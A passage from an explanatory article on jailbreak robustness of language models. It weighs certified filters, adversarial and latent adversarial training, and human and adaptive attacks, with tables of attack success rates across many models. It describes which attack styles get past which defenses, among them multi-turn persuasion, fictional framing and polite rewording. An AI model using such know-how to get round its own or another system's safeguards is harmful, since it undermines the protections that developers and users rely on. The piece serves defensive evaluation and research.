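where δ measures how different the copies of the attacked message are from the copies of the original. It is 0 if both messages produce every possible copy equally often, and 1 if they have no copies in common. For random masking, δ is 1 − β^d, which gives the bound that Chen and colleagues use.

Masking is easy to analyze because the defender knows the probability of every copy. A defender who uses paraphrases would have to prove that δ is small for every rewording an attacker might choose. An ideal paraphraser would always turn the plain request and the diary request into the same short question, so δ would be 0. A real one will rarely produce the same sentence from both, so δ will be close to 1 and the guarantee will be nearly worthless.

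Testing a sample of rewordings doesn't show that the filter catches them all. If a language model generates 1,000 versions of the film request at random and the filter catches every one, the cinema can be 99% confident that the filter misses fewer than 0.46% of such versions. But a filter that misses 0.4% still lets through about one in 250, and an attacker doesn't have to choose wordings at random.

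A proof can cover rewordings that somebody has defined precisely. If the cinema lists five options for each of four words in the plain request, it can run the filter on all 625 combinations. Kumar and colleagues mention earlier certificates of this type, based on fixed lists of synonyms. Such a list would not include the diary request unless somebody had thought of it.

The set of "every text that asks for the ending" has no comparable definition. By Tramèr and colleagues' argument about perfect distances, a perfect test of whether a text asks for the ending would already be a perfect filter, so the cinema would not need the proof. Poursaeed and colleagues had the same difficulty with pictures, and wrote that it was unclear even how to define a provable defense against unrestricted attacks. A proof for a larger, well-defined set of rewordings is possible in principle, but its value would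 depend on how many real attacks fall inside that set.

### Questions for the seller

Before paying for a certified filter, the cinema should ask:

- Which changes does the proof cover? It may cover added words but not swaps, or the reverse. Even two norms on the same picture can differ a lot. By a conversion rule in the 2025 paper by Cullen, Montague and colleagues, an ℓ2 radius of 1 on a CIFAR-10 picture guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.018, or fewer than five of the 255 color steps.
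- Around which inputs does it hold? The cinema should ask how often the bare filter recognizes requests written by people who were trying to get past it. A score on requests as blunt as those in AdvBench doesn't answer this.
- What does it assume about the attack? A defender can state a limit on added tokens exactly. If the proof instead assumes that attacks are fragile or look suspicious, the attacker decides whether the assumption is true.
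- How many harmless messages does the filter reject? A filter that labels everything harmful has a certified detection rate of 100% for suffixes of any length. With erase-and-check, the certified rate is the same for 200 erased tokens as for 20, so the advertised number can't reveal the cost of a higher limit. The cinema would have to measure that on its own customers' questions, including the many that mention killers and endings without asking for either.

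## Whether robustness to bounded attacks carries over to free-form ones

A certificate against token edits doesn't cover the diary request. But developers can also train the assistant itself to withstand small changes, which might help it recognize forbidden requests more reliably in any wording. The proofs don't show whether it does, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

### From one kind of image change to another

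The usual way to make a network resist bounded attacks is adversarial training. During training, a program repeatedly searches the ball around each picture for the change that most increases the network's error, and the network learns to label the changed picture correctly.

Adversarial training mostly helps against the kind of change it uses, as Jordan and colleagues found for noise and rotations. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, tested this more broadly with 32 attacks of five types on networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Robustness to one type didn't always bring robustness to another, and sometimes reduced it.

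Bounding attacks by a different distance can help. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, measured the distance between two pictures by comparing a neural network's internal values for them, and found that this distance agrees well with people's judgments. They then trained networks against changes that stayed within a small distance by this measure. They tested the networks on five diverse attacks not used in training, and counted a picture as correct only if the network labeled it correctly under all five. Their networks scored more than twice as high as the next best one.

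So robustness from training against bounded attacks can carry over to new attacks if the distance used for the bound roughly matches how different two pictures look to people. But these new attacks all modify a given picture, so we can't infer from the result how the networks would handle a picture made from scratch.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) apply lessons from image models to language models. Training on a fixed set of attacks fails quickly once attackers adapt. Training that searches for new attacks at every step has produced real robustness, but only to the kind of attack it searches for.

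### From short suffixes to long ones

Robustness to short suffix attacks seems to carry over to longer ones. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* that training a model on suffixes of about √M tokens can teach it to resist suffixes of about M tokens.

They prove a version of this for a much simpler system, a one-layer transformer with no nonlinear steps. Its input is N solved examples of a regression problem rather than text. Each example is a list x of d numbers and an answer y = w · x, where the weights w are hidden. The transformer then has to predict the answer for a new x. The attacker appends M more examples and may shift the x in each of them by an ℓ2 distance of up to ε.

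Fu and colleagues compare each shift to the choice of a suffix token. If we write each token as a vector of zeros with a single 1, swapping one token for another changes the vector by an ℓ2 distance of √2.

Suppose the system trains on suffixes of length M_train and then faces suffixes of length M_test. Its average error is at most of the order of

d + d²/N + N² × M_test² / M_train⁴.

The last term stays the same when the attack becomes four times as long and the training suffix only twice as long. The fraction M_test² / M_train⁴ is 1 both for M_train = 10 and M_test = 100 and for M_train = 20 and M_test = 400.

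The theorem describes how an upper limit on the error grows, which is weaker than showing that the system is robust. The limit is also very loose. Its full version is always above 2V, where V is the total variance of the numbers in x. A system that ignored its input and always predicted zero would have an average error of V/2, and no attacker could increase it, so the theorem can't show that the trained system does any better than that.

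The case for the √M rule therefore rests on the experiments. Fu and colleagues trained five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters against GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. For GCG, the attack success rate rose with √M_test / M_train on all five models, with correlations above 0.7. Training on 20-token suffixes cut the success rate by at least 30% in every setting, even against 120-token suffixes. For Vicuna, this training took 13.8 hours, compared with 20.4 hours for training on 50-token suffixes.

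The correlations don't establish that the relationship involves a square root, because success would also correlate with other ratios that rise with the attack's length and fall with the training length. The pattern was weak or absent for some other suffix attacks, in some cases because training had already reduced their success to almost nothing. Even so, developers can save time by training on fairly short suffixes.

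Suffix length doesn't measure how the request itself is worded, so the diary request counts as an attack with a suffix of length zero. Every training example keeps the plain request and adds tokens after it.

Fu and colleagues also tried PAIR and DeepInception, two attacks that don't use suffixes. DeepInception places the request inside nested fictional scenes. The table shows success rates on 100 harmful requests for each suffix length used in training.

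| Attack and model | No training | 5 tokens | 20 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Vicuna | 84% | 53% | 42% | 55% |
| PAIR, Qwen2.5 | 71% | 20% | 25% | 26% |
| DeepInception, Vicuna | 76% | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepInception, Qwen2.5 | 89% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Training on suffixes clearly helped against rewritten requests. But PAIR's success rate fell about as far after training on five-token suffixes as after training on 50-token ones, so making the bounded problem harder didn't help further.

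It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the suffixes. The training taught the models to refuse harmful requests, and the table has no column for models trained to refuse the same requests without suffixes.

### Training against changes inside the model

Searching for suffixes is slow, but a language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a program can adjust those numbers as easily as pixels. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, use this to define a norm ball around a request. The model learns to refuse even when an attacker moves each token's embedding by an ℓ2 distance of up to ε, which they set at 5–10% of an average embedding's size.

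A shift that small will rarely turn one word into another, so the ball around the plain film request probably contains no other message that a customer could type. Any protection against real jailbreaks would then have to come from robustness that transfers to messages outside the ball.

Robustness to bounded embedding attacks carried over substantially to free-form ones. Xhonneux and colleagues tested five small models with GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, and average robustness improved for every model. PAIR succeeded 10% of the time against Zephyr after embedding-based training, compared with 40% against a version trained on GCG suffixes. The embedding method also needed at least 299 times less computation.

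On two of the other models, Phi-3 and Mistral, PAIR still had a high success rate. A second version of the training reduced the success rate of all three attacks to 0% on Phi-3, but that result covers only 40 requests, so it is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. When Xhonneux and colleagues used the second version on another model but left the attacks out of the training, robustness didn't improve, which suggests that practicing refusals isn't enough by itself.

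Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, shift embeddings and also apply ℓ2-bounded changes to the model's internal values at four of its layers. They expected this to work better because deeper layers represent text more abstractly. Their bound resembles the distance that Laidlaw and colleagues used for pictures, except that they change the internal values directly, so there may be no text that would produce the changed values.

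The table gives success rates for Llama 3 8B. The middle column is the control missing from Fu and colleagues' experiment.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training only | Refusal training with bounded internal changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Many-shot jailbreaking with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Starting the model's answer for it | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |

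Refusal training alone worked well against GCG but not against PAIR. Adding the bounded changes cut the remaining success of both attacks by about 77%. This is the clearest evidence that bounded training can help against rewriting, although PAIR had little success even on the original model. The model's score on a general-knowledge exam fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues found the trained model relatively hard to jailbreak by hand, but they managed it with an innocent-sounding question.

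Xhonneux and colleagues report a stranger failure, in which the Zephyr model trained on GCG suffixes refused "Tell me a story" but agreed to "Could you please tell me a story?" Most requests in the training data were commands, such as "Tell me" or "Give instructions." The model also refused harmful requests phrased as commands but agreed to those phrased as polite questions. Xhonneux and colleagues saw the same pattern in their own models.

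An assistant trained this way might refuse the plain film request but answer it with "Could you please" in front. That adds only three words, so distance from the original request doesn't explain the failure. The models had learned, in part, to refuse a style of request, which made them both less safe and less useful to honest users.

### People with half an hour and several messages

PAIR is only one way of rewriting a request, and a fairly weak one. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had experienced testers try to obtain answers to 240 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. The testers worked in a chat window, with up to 30 minutes per attempt and no limit on messages. Up to three people worked on each request.

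One of the defenses was Sheshadri and colleagues' latent adversarial training, applied to the same base model, Llama 3 8B. Another was Circuit Breakers, which retrains a model so that its internal processing breaks down when it begins to produce harmful content. The third, DERTA, trains a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer.

| Defense | GCG | PAIR | At least one of six automated attacks | People |
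|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent adversarial training | 2.9% | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| Circuit Breakers | 2.9% | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| DERTA | 35.0% | 29.6% | 68.3% | 87.9% |

Automated attacks rarely succeeded against latent adversarial training, but human attackers got past it on three quarters of the requests. Their successful attempts took 17 minutes on average.

The comparison doesn't include an undefended model, so it doesn't prove that the training was useless against people. One tester found the trained model only marginally harder to break than ordinary Llama 3, while others called it one of the hardest they had worked on. Li and colleagues also warn against comparing the last two columns directly. The automated attacks sent a single message, and some had access to the model's internals, which the testers lacked.

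The number of messages may explain much of the difference. About 92% of the successful conversations contained more than one message from the tester. But testers could continue as long as they liked, so we don't know how many of these conversations could have succeeded with one message.

People can also change tactics. One tester found that a trick they had relied on against an earlier defense rarely worked against latent adversarial training, then found another that did. Rando and colleagues point out that people find better jailbreaks than automated search does, the reverse of what happens in image research. Many successful jailbreaks depend on personas, long conversations or social pressure, which are hard to express as a quantity that a program can maximize.

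### Attacks built for a particular defense

Nasr and colleagues show that automated rewriting can also be very effective if the attacker puts in more effort. They attacked 12 published defenses, choosing and tuning a method for each. In one method, a language model proposes attack texts and is retrained on the score each one receives, so it gradually learns what works against that defense.

This method succeeded on 100% of HarmBench requests against Circuit Breakers. It also succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds an optimized safety text to the prompt, and a gradient-based attack reached 96%. The example given for RPO is a single message in fluent English that presents the request as research for a thriller.

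Only these two of the 12 defenses were mainly intended to stop jailbreaks. The others deal with prompt injection, where the results were similar. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a fixed set of attacks and 96% against an adaptive attack. PIGuard, the most resistant of the filters, let through 71% of attacks.

More than 500 people also took part in a contest to break some of these defenses. On a selected subset of prompt-injection cases, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The participants' success rate was 100%, but this counts a case as a success if any participant broke it, so it doesn't measure how likely a single attacker is to succeed.

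These results are strong evidence against relying on tests with old attacks, but they don't measure how much protection a defense adds. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers large computing budgets and didn't try to find the smallest budget that would have worked. A defense that can be broken with a day of computation may still deter a casual attacker, which is the argument for measuring robustness by the hours an expert needs to break a defense.

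They also didn't test either of the methods that train against bounded internal changes. Circuit Breakers is the closest comparison, because it also works on the model's internal values and scored similarly to latent adversarial training against automated attacks in Li and colleagues' tests. Latent adversarial training probably wouldn't hold up much better against an attacker trained specifically to beat it.

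### Why token search won an earlier comparison

In Boreiko and colleagues' comparison, the token search PRS did far better than the rewriting attack PAIR, even with their filter in place. The ranking depends on the defense, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that rewriting is the greater danger.

The survey *SoK* tested LLM-Adaptive, which, like PRS, combines a token search with a template, and ActorBreaker, in which a language model spreads the request over several messages. The table gives success rates with and without Circuit Breakers. The last column is calculated from the survey's reported reductions.

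| Base model and attack | No added defense | With Circuit Breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, LLM-Adaptive | 97% | 10% |
| Llama 3 8B, PAIR | 37% | 9% |
| Llama 3 8B, ActorBreaker | 68% | 51% |
| Mistral 7B, LLM-Adaptive | 91% | 9% |
| Mistral 7B, PAIR | 80% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B, ActorBreaker | 76% | 28% |

Token search was the best of the three attacks on both unprotected models. With the defense, it did much worse than ActorBreaker on Llama and worse than both rewriting attacks on Mistral. Boreiko and colleagues' filter, by contrast, targeted odd-looking text, and PRS could adapt to it fairly easily.

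The quality of the rewriting matters too. Li and colleagues measured a 5.4% success rate for PAIR against Circuit Breakers, while Nasr and colleagues reached 100% with a model trained for the purpose. The two tests used different set-ups, but the wide gap suggests that PAIR's low scores are due more to its own weakness than to the limits of rewriting in general.

Even the developer's system prompt can change an attack's success rate. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept each attack text fixed and gave the target model a system prompt describing an ordinary personality. One such prompt raised the success rate of a token-search attack on Llama 2 7B from 2% to 58%, while AutoDAN's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 54% to as low as 2%.

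Park and colleagues had prepared all the attacks without these system prompts, so the increase wasn't due to a better attack. Boreiko and colleagues used a system prompt with safety instructions, while Li and colleagues used one that only called the model a helpful assistant. Differences of 10 or 20 points between such papers are therefore hard to interpret. The gap between 10% and 75% for latent adversarial training is harder to dismiss, because both figures come from the same paper and were measured on the same model with the same requests.

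### Newer models

*SoK* also tested larger models released in 2024 and 2025. The table includes the ReNeLLM attack, which rewords a request and hides it inside an innocent-looking task.

| Model | LLM-Adaptive | PAIR | ReNeLLM | ActorBreaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 0% | 16.5% | 68.5% | 53% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | 14% | 79.5% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% | 54.5% | 27% | 25% |
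| Qwen2.5-Max | 0% | 47.5% | 0% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99% | 54% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95% | 80% | 81% | 64.5% |

The first four models almost completely resisted the token-search attack, but at least one rewriting attack succeeded against each of them on more than half of the requests. ReNeLLM's results also suggest that an attacker doesn't always need a long conversation. No rewriting attack worked best on every model, so a test with only one could have missed a serious weakness.

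*SoK* attributes the low success rates for LLM-Adaptive to better safety training, and access may be another reason. The first four models are closed, while anyone can download the last two, on which the attack succeeded at least 95% of the time. The survey lists LLM-Adaptive as an attack that uses a substitute model when the target's internals are inaccessible, and searching on a substitute may have produced worse attacks. Developers may also have trained their models on the attack's template, which was already public.

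These figures also don't show that closed models had become safe from token edits. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the prefix search from 2026, got nearly all exchanges past Anthropic's safety filter. A model that resists one token-edit attack can still fail against a better one, just as a model that resists PAIR can fail against a human attacker.
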